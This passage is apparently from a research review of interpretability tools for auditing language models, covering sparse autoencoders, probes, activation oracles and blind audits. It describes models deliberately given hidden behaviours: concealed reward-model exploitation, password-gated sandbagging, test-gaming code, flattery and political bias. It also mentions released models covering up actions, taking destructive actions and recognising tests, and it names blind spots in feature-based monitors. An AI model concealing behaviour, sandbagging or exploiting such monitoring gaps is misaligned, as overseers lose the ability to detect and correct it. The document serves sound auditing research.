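Random features can do this well because a random direction responds weakly to many concepts, and a large dictionary contains some that happen to align more closely with any given concept. If random directions were spread evenly over Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 would have a similarity of about 0.09 with a chosen concept, more than four times the typical value.

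The editing results from the other layer and from Llama are harder to interpret because the trained SAEs barely worked there. They scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, so their tie with random baselines is not informative.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. A label accuracy of 0.9 therefore isn't enough to show that the network uses a feature. An auditor also needs to know what a random baseline scored on the same model.

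### Artificial data with known features

A random baseline can show that a test is too easy, but not which features an SAE missed. To check for missed features, researchers make artificial activations by choosing a set of directions, deciding at random which are active and how strongly, and adding them together. They give the SAE only the sums, then compare its dictionary with the directions they chose.

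Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When every feature was equally common, TopK, the type that Gao and colleagues had used on GPT-4, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200.

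Real concepts vary greatly in frequency, so the researchers then made some features thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE now explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries suggested the same bias towards common features, but measuring the share of features an SAE misses requires a test where the features are known.

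*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most features belong to trees, such as "golden retriever" under "dog" under "animal", and a feature can be active only if its parent is. Some features also tend to occur together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 dictionary entries, because SAEs for real models presumably have fewer entries than the model has concepts. At most a quarter of the true features can therefore have their own entry.

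The benchmark pairs each SAE feature with a true one and measures how closely their directions agree. A perfect SAE would score 1. Chanin later trained 35 SAEs of five types on this data, and their average similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, or angles of roughly 56 to 38 degrees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether features activated at the right times. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a feature's activations that were correct with the share of true occurrences it detected. The best SAE scored about 0.88. If both shares are 0.88, a feature misses 12 of every 100 occurrences and produces 12 false alarms. Linear probes trained on the same data averaged 0.974, but they had labelled examples of every feature, which an auditor would not have for an unknown concept.

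Reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to feature quality. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but matched the true features badly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more of the variance, but their features got worse. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly but had the best features. Each SAE takes only 15 to 20 minutes to train on an H100 chip, so developers can try many designs.

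Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. It guarantees that concepts are directions, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This reasoning holds only if the artificial data is no harder than real data in other respects. They estimate that N random features in D dimensions overlap by an amount proportional to √(ln N / D), and that their benchmark has about as much overlap as a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. By the same formula, the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions overlap about two and a half times as much as those in the benchmark, so SAEs may do better on real models than the 7 to 9 per cent suggests.

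Success on artificial data is weaker evidence about real models than failure is. TopK did far better than its rivals on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but on Gemma its randomised versions were about as competitive as those of the other types. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage came from the simplified data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution more generally that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or whether all of them are directions. An SAE tuned to a benchmark's assumptions about these properties can still fail on a model where they differ.

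### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Artificial data can also show whether the usual tests reward better SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the suite that most SAE developers use. A good test should give nearly the same score when repeated, give better scores as an SAE trains, and agree with the true answer where one exists.

Two of the tests failed badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data where all the doctors are men. The researcher removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built an artificial SAE whose features were exactly the true ones, and with the standard 10 features removed, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, better SAEs tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64).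 The other test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing the features for one category damages only the classifier for that category. Its standard score barely correlated with SAE quality. When 500 features were removed, SAEs trained on real activations scored lower on both tests as training went on.

Detection tests were more reliable, especially a version that uses 113 datasets instead of five. With one feature per concept, a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs is large enough to trust on the 113-dataset version, while the five-dataset version requires a difference of 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version, and their trained SAE scored 0.03 higher than the frozen-decoder SAE. They averaged over three runs, which makes smaller differences meaningful, but the test's imprecision may still partly explain why the scores were so close.

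Even the better tests were unreliable at detecting small differences. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably told the variants apart. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which is known to be misleading. On several other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

The label and editing tests have no equivalent on artificial data, because artificial features have no names and there is no language model to edit. This is a serious gap for auditors, who rely on labels more than on anything else an SAE provides.

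### SAEs against linear probes

An auditor who already knows which concept to look for can skip these problems and test which method detects it best. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Using activations from Gemma-2-9B, it compared five ordinary methods, including linear probes, with probes limited to the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two answers.

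Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose a method for each task, then measured its score on the test data. This avoids favouring SAEs by accident, because a researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score for each task will find that some win by chance. They ran the procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of examples, it selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than when SAE probes were excluded.

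The researchers expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, since a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn the wrong thing. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and randomly corrupted the labels of up to half the training examples. On average, SAE probes brought no improvement in any of these conditions. Ordinary probes generally did better in eight further tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

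SAEs also seemed useful for finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but the team then got similar results with simpler methods. Their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a pattern in which promising results disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative method.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Linear probes did better and needed little compute. The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research for the time being but did not abandon SAEs, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

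Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusion. He argued that the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which might be false even with a perfect SAE. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but the gap was large enough to suggest that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He had also changed his mind because of several other failures, including attempts to make models forget information.

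Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the comparison starts with a human concept. If a model's concept of harmful intent differs slightly from the benchmark's, a probe trained on the benchmark's labels will learn the benchmark's version. An SAE feature for the model's version would then score worse, even though it describes the model more accurately. This is a reasonable objection to using the scores to measure understanding, but it doesn't help someone who needs to catch harmful prompts.

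Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use the labels to decide which features a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar. One of their probes detected the phrase "living room" using eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and keeping only the top-ranked feature improved results on unfamiliar examples in two of three tasks. The gains were modest, at 0.02 and 0.05 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and ranking the examples perfectly scores 1.

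### New combinations of familiar concepts

Successful linear probes do not always generalise well. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested probes and SAEs on combinations of concepts that had not occurred together in training. Both failed, even when each concept had appeared separately in training.

The earlier example of three concepts in two neurons shows how a probe can fail. The arrows for A, B and C are 120 degrees apart. Suppose the training data contains A with B, at (0.5, 0.87), and B with C, at (−1, 0), and the probe has to detect A. It separates the two points with a line halfway between them. A with C, at (0.5, −0.87), lies on that line, so the probe gives a 50 per cent probability that A is present. A method that uses all three arrows can do better, since A with C is the only pair that produces this activation.

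Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this kind of method on larger artificial problems. The method searches for the few directions that best add up to each activation. When they supplied the true directions, it recovered new combinations almost perfectly, so the information was available. With the SAE's directions, the same search still did worse. The main problem was therefore the dictionary, many of whose directions were badly wrong, and a better encoder would not have solved it. An older way of learning dictionaries worked better on small problems but also failed on large ones.

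Theory suggests that linear methods will struggle more as more concepts are active at once. If a model stores a million concepts and 100 are active, a search of this kind needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions, which is between these two estimates, though the estimates ignore constant factors.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the search with a learned dictionary also beat TopK SAEs on all eight detection datasets. However, it requires a new calculation for every input, whereas an SAE needs only one pass through its encoder. Auditors who use probes as monitors could take a less demanding step based on this work and test the probes on combinations deliberately left out of the training data.

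### Cues that nobody suspects

Most defences of SAEs now depend on their use for finding concepts an auditor has not thought of. The DeepMind researcher who replied to Marks said most of the interesting applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses. One of his colleagues agreed that SAEs could be useful for this, like other methods that group unlabelled data, but was unsure whether they were better than black-box methods, which need no expensive training beforehand.

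Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding unforeseen problems. He sees more value in cases where people know about a problem but lack the data to isolate it. For example, a classifier learned to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were perfectly correlated. Marks and colleagues removed its dependence on gender by reading the feature labels and deleting the features related to gender, without using any examples that separated the two. Deleting gendered words from the text, a simpler method, later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is less confident that the method will work on harder ones. He still argues that interpretability could solve problems of this kind when almost no other technique could. Another participant doubted that such cases would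 be common if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

The most direct early test of discovery had discouraging results, though it involved older tools and image classifiers. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on spurious cues, such as a blurred background, so that they would know the right answer. They tested three kinds of explanation: maps of important pixels, scores for human concepts, and lists of the training images that most influenced a decision. None was effective when the user did not already suspect the cue, especially if it was as hard to see as a blur. The maps also sometimes made a classifier appear to rely on a cue when it did not. Tests that reveal the cue in advance overstate how useful an explanation would be in an audit, because a user who knows the cue can check the explanation for it.

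Artificial data can't fully test SAEs, because finding a direction is only part of the task. Someone also has to notice it among thousands of others and recognise that it matters. Testing that requires a language model with a hidden behaviour and auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. AuditBench is a collection of models built for such blind audits.

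## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers usually plant a behaviour for a blind audit by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Because they know what they planted, they can score the auditors' findings as right or wrong.

The planted behaviour has to be hard to discover by asking the model. Fine-tuned models often describe such behaviour when questioned, so researchers usually train them further to deny it.

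### The hidden-objective game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted behaviour. The behaviour concerned reward models, which are networks that imitate human ratings. Developers train chat models to write replies that reward models score highly, so a chat model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

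The researchers who prepared the game invented 52 such mistakes, including that reward models give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Haiku on documents that presented all 52 as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the supposed high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models. They then trained it not to admit this.

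After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the model's odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to identify errors in reward models as the cause and list the 52 errors.

The three teams that had a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed. The successful teams broke through when they found the small set of documents about reward-model errors. They could then read the list of errors or prompt the model for it.

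One researcher on the best-performing team found the training documents about reward-model errors after 90 minutes of work with an SAE. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features, one of which responded to those documents.

Anthropic then searched the training data for the same sentence using semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and found the documents just as well. The SAE had therefore added little at the step that decided the game, although it had looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was concealing.

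SAEs did better on a different task. Searching the training data for an omelette recipe that contains chocolate returns only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote such a recipe were for reward-model errors, and switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This result is more impressive because the SAE connected a behaviour to a cause that shares no words with it. But the researchers already knew the cause, so the test doesn't show that an auditor would have picked out the right features.

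Four teams are too few to separate the value of data access from differences in skill, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. It also notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything wrong with a model.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The original sometimes revealed its planted behaviour when researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation (1.2 per cent of samples) or continue a third-person description of "the assistant" (11.4 per cent). Both methods almost always failed on the replica.

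Anthropic's auditors had used an SAE trained partly on the planted documents. The replication used a standard SAE for the original Llama, which still had a feature that was active when the model exploited an error, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. In ordinary text, this feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor would have learned very little from its label. It was among the 20 most active features on the data the researchers examined, but they did not run a blind game, so they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

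### A game with innocent models

Auditors in the hidden-objective game had one model and knew that something was wrong with it. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a harder game in which some of the models were harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that one team prepared five models. Two of them deliberately did badly on tests of ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

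The auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to inspect the five models, then another 80 in which they could also train them. In the first phase, they classified one model correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In the second phase, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

The 240 hours come to 48 per model, whereas one researcher found Anthropic's documents in 90 minutes. The results of a blind audit evidently depend heavily on what the organisers plant and what they give the auditors. A game in which every model has a planted behaviour also cannot measure false alarms, which were the larger problem here.

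### Reading activations as words

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs a tool that produces words. SAE labels are one source, and the logit lens is a simpler one that requires no training. At the end of a language model, each word w has its own direction u_w, and the model scores the word by taking the dot product of that direction with the final activation. Every layer adds its output to the same running total, so an auditor can apply this last step early, to the activation h_ℓ at a middle layer ℓ:

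score_ℓ(w) = u_w · h_ℓ

Real models also rescale the activation first, but this example leaves that step out. Suppose the direction for "smile" is (1, 0) and the direction for "face" is (0.5, 1). At a middle layer the activation is (4, 1), so "smile" scores 4 and "face" scores 3. Later layers add (−3, 2), which makes the final activation (1, 3). "Smile" then scores 1 and "face" scores 3.5, so the model writes "face". The output never includes "smile", but the logit lens ranks it first at the middle layer.

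*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) examines models trained to play Taboo, in which they give hints about a secret word but must not say it. The secret word often had a high probability in the middle-to-late layers. In a model whose word was "smile", an SAE feature for that word was also strongly active.

The method is less reliable when the model doesn't need to use its secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model: Taboo models, models that acted as though they knew the user's gender but denied it, and models that obeyed coded instructions without revealing them. A small language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from a conversation and the output of one tool. SAEs and the logit lens generally improved its guesses. The same information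 taken from the model before fine-tuning mostly didn't help, so the clues came from the planted secret.

A black-box method called prefilling worked better. It forces the reply to begin with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. Prefilling revealed the user's gender and the coded instructions more than 90 per cent of the time. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations. An auditor can read a concept from activations only if the input makes the model use that concept.

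### Activation oracles

The logit lens returns single words or parts of words, which is awkward if the secret is an instruction or a habit. An activation oracle answers questions in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study to answer questions about activations. The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and saves its activations. The oracle then receives a question, such as "What is the secret word?", preceded by a row of question marks as placeholders for the saved activations.

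At each placeholder, the researchers add a saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h near the start of the network:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the same length as h without changing its direction, so that activations from any layer have a suitable strength when added to h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 10), h has length 5, so the formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and adds it to h to give (3, 9).

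Training used about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle answered questions about another conversation's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words before or after the point where the activations came from. Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then used each oracle on fine-tuned versions of its model without retraining the oracle.

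On the Taboo models, the oracle found the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. On the coded instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

These scores can be hard to interpret because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a name. The oracle had to supply facts that were not in the prompt, such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for open models got about 14 per cent right, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35 per cent. The oracles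 therefore recover some knowledge that is not in the text. But the open models answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of what the models knew.

Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles frequently guess wrong, and that they answer even when their confidence is low because they weren't trained to express doubt. An oracle's answer describes a concept but doesn't identify which direction in the activations represents it, or whether changing that direction would change the output, so an auditor has to test the answer by other means.

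### Auditing 56 models automatically

Human auditors are scarce, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the auditor, which let them repeat every audit many times. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours. One version flatters every user, another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, a third favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a fourth writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem.

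The researchers trained 56 models, four for each behaviour, by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to keep it secret. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The weaker secrecy training used examples of replies that kept the behaviour secret. The stronger version also included replies that revealed it, as examples of what to avoid.

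Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, conducted the audits. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. Each tool was tested in 896 audits, with 16 runs for each model.

| Tool added to chat | Successful audits |
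|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying in a chat. With automatic prompts, a second language model writes up to 100 inputs, and the auditor receives all the results at once. This determined whether a tool helped a great deal or not at all.

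The best result depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion with automatic prompts succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits of document-trained models with weaker secrecy training, and 82.6 per cent with stronger secrecy training. Its overall success rate was 58.0 per cent, so it must have averaged only about 31 per cent on the conversation-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own faults probably produces similar documents when it continues raw text. In that case, the tool gives the auditor something close to access to the training data, which decided the outcome of the hidden-objective game.

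The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. With weaker secrecy training, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to an average of 46.9 per cent on document-trained models and made hardly any difference on conversation-trained ones. With stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and by 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. The conversation-trained models with stronger secrecy training were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2 per cent across tools. On these models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points compared with chat, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

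An auditor of a real model would not know which of ten guesses was right and would have to investigate all of them. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often auditors would raise false alarms on models without one. Activation oracles and one form of steering raise the white-box average, while SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit on any of the four types of model.

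### The model that opposed AI regulation

One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user mentions specific legislation. This is difficult to find by chatting, because the model behaves normally on most other subjects and an auditor has little reason to ask about this one. For the document-trained version with weaker secrecy training, Sheshadri and colleagues report these results:

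| Tools available | Successes in 16 runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 |
| Chat and SAEs | 8 |
| Chat and activation oracles | 14 |
| Chat and prefilling, with automatic prompts | 15 |
| Chat and text completion, with automatic prompts | 15 |

The SAE tool collected features from 50 general questions about the model. These included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. The auditor followed up on these subjects in further chat with the model and found that it was critical of AI regulation in particular.

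The gap between 14 and 15 is too small to be informative with so few runs. If SAEs made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 1 and 8 would occur by chance about once in 65 comparisons. But the researchers chose this case because the tools helped. They had also used this model, along with 11 others, to adjust the tools, including the filter that selects which SAE features the auditor sees. The case therefore shows what the tools can do under favourable conditions.

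By contrast, no white-box tool helped expose the model that is always positive with Anthropic researchers. When the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could have the model write many user messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version. Both versions had weaker secrecy training. The users in these messages kept claiming to work at Anthropic, which prompted the auditor to test how the model treated people from different companies.

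### Why useful evidence often failed to help

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not improve actual audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

The auditor often didn't use its tools, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. Automatic prompts helped because the auditor no longer had to come up with good inputs itself.

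Other tools led the auditor away from methods that were working. After reading Petri's summaries, it tested the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its tests to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. When the model's planted behaviour was withholding information to protect animals, the auditor identified it in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have.

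An auditor may still miss the right explanation when it has relevant evidence. For the model that cheats on coding tests, the SAE tool reported a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who knows about the cheating can see the connection, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and programming and missed it. The auditor made a similar mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, and the auditor took this for flattery.

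The volume of output makes this harder for white-box tools. The SAE tool took the 50 strongest features at every token of 50 prompts. At 40 tokens per prompt, that would be 100,000 entries. The researchers had to filter the output twice before the auditor could use it. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might cope better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as such models improve. For now, tests that credit an SAE with having the right feature somewhere in its dictionary will overestimate its value in an audit.

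### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to read

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can leave marks in a model that ordinary training wouldn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 fine-tuned models and the models they came from on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer:

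δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but when the researchers read δ with the logit lens and a related method, they got words about the planted subject, such as "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about cakes. A well-hidden behaviour should have left little trace in δ on unrelated texts. When they added a multiple of δ to the activations of a model trained to give risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. A language model given these results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only ask questions, and specific details over 30 times better.

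The likely cause is that all the training examples share a subject. Suppose shifting every activation towards "cakes" improves the model's predictions by 1 unit on each text about cakes and worsens them by 0.3 on any other text. If all the training texts are about cakes, training will favour the shift. If there are ten other texts for each one about cakes, the shift improves predictions by 1 unit in total but worsens them by 3, so training will suppress it. The experiments are consistent with this account. Removing the shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, and mixing unrelated data into the training set mostly eliminated the shift. In some cases, though, the extra data made it harder for the model to learn the intended behaviour.

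Addressing this objection has already changed one set of results. In an early draft of the secret-knowledge study, the Taboo and gender models had no unrelated conversations in their training data, and white-box tools worked unrealistically well on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as much unrelated data. In the final version, every tool was largely ineffective on Taboo when the auditor asked for the word directly.

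Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give bad financial, medical or sporting advice, using equal amounts of planted and ordinary data. On these models, both their oracle and the method based on δ averaged 2 out of 5, the score given for identifying the subject, such as risky finance, without noticing that anything is wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved well outside their narrow subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

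Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the AuditBench models could have the same weakness. On average, white-box tools helped only with document-trained models, the kind in which earlier work had found readable traces. But black-box tools also did best on these models, so document training may just make a behaviour easier to find by any method.

Models with planted behaviours can differ from natural ones in unintended ways. In the first version of AuditBench, about 11 per cent of the training pairs for the stronger secrecy training contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been. Some of the resulting models finished their replies by inventing the user's next message. The researchers discovered this by scanning 11,060 audit transcripts, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

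In some ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones. Some models with planted behaviours are trained to withstand hundreds of attempts to make them confess, which few developers would do by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it in writing, so auditors lose a source of evidence they might have with a model that schemes on its own. Since planting a behaviour can make it either easier or harder to find, success rates on planted behaviours can't be adjusted by a fixed amount to predict success on a released model. Narrow fine-tuning mainly favours tools that read activations, yet those tools still did worse than the best black-box ones.

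### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden behaviour

A newer method uses the speed of learning as evidence. If a model already has a behaviour that appears only in rare situations, a small change to its weights may be enough to make it appear everywhere. A model without the behaviour has to learn it from the beginning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a random fraction p of the adjustable weights to change. They compare how strongly the model then shows the behaviour with the result of changing all of them:

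R = score with fraction p / score with all weights

If a model scores 60 with 5 per cent of the weights and 80 with all of them, R is 0.75. If a control model scores 8 and 80, its R is 0.1, and the auditor has reason to suspect the first model. The fraction of weights matters, because with too few neither model learns anything, and with too many both learn easily. In most of the experiments, the right range was between 3 and 25 per cent.

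Kane and colleagues first planted five behaviours in small models. Each behaviour appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of black-box attack could not distinguish these models from controls, but limited fine-tuning with 5 per cent of the weights distinguished all five from their controls. The researchers also tested each model on all five behaviours without a control. Four of the five models quickly learned their own behaviour but not the others. None of the models learned the fifth behaviour, laziness, well.

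They then tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, all trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. This combination had been the hardest to audit in the Llama versions. The fine-tuning examples were related to the planted behaviour but did not match it. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the examples were texts dismissing a company's internal safety checks and calling for rapid deployment. All seven models learned faster than the original Qwen, most clearly with 10 to 20 per cent of the weights. The experiments took about 72 hours of H200 time.

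Kane and colleagues chose these seven because their behaviours were clearly visible before the test. The original Qwen is also an imperfect control. It had none of the extra training that the AuditBench models received, so some of the difference might come from that training in general. The researchers report signs that the method works on behaviours nobody planted, but they have not measured how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and they have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

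The method also solves a narrower problem than the one the AuditBench auditor faced. An auditor using it has to suspect a behaviour and write a few hundred examples of it before testing, then write another set for each further suspicion. A positive result doesn't identify the situations in which the behaviour appears, so someone still has to search for them.

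## Interpretability in the audits of released models

When a company audits a model before release, nobody has planted a behaviour in it, so the auditors have no known answer to check their findings against. They look for misalignment, meaning aims or habits that the developer did not intend, and must judge how far to trust what they find. The most detailed public accounts of doing this with white-box tools are in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models.

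Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. White-box evidence is only one input to such ratings. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the other inputs for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, as monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

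OpenAI's system cards are shorter than Anthropic's. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, had read Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 when he called the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" in his review, *GPT 5.5*. Google DeepMind has released sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models, but these don't show what it checks in its commercial Gemini models. Either company may do more white-box work than it publishes.

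### What Anthropic looks for before a release

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's summary of the model's card, the SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which active features had influenced the output.

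An automated system then used some of the features to flag transcripts. hugobowne's *Section 4b* describes how it periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and monitored features for deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). It flagged two cases in which Mythos Preview covered up something it had done. Anthropic used the same system for Opus 4.7, keeping transcripts on which a feature exceeded its 99th percentile and having people review them in groups.

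A percentile threshold keeps the workload manageable, but it sends about 1 per cent of the data to reviewers whether or not the model has done anything wrong. The number of alarms therefore doesn't show how common a problem is. Reviewers also never see misbehaviour that activates its feature only moderately, or misbehaviour for which nobody chose a feature.

Mythos 5, released in June, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not solve the problem, because it already represents them as forbidden. But a feature for wrongdoing would likely also be active if the model were merely processing text about restrictions. Suppressing the feature and repeating the task would be more informative.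 If destructive actions became more common, the feature had been restraining the model, and if they became rarer, it had contributed to them.

Anthropic has done this kind of causal test on models' awareness of being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic's internal and external analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in the activations, then suppressed it to see whether the model's behaviour changed (Yalvaçer, *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*).

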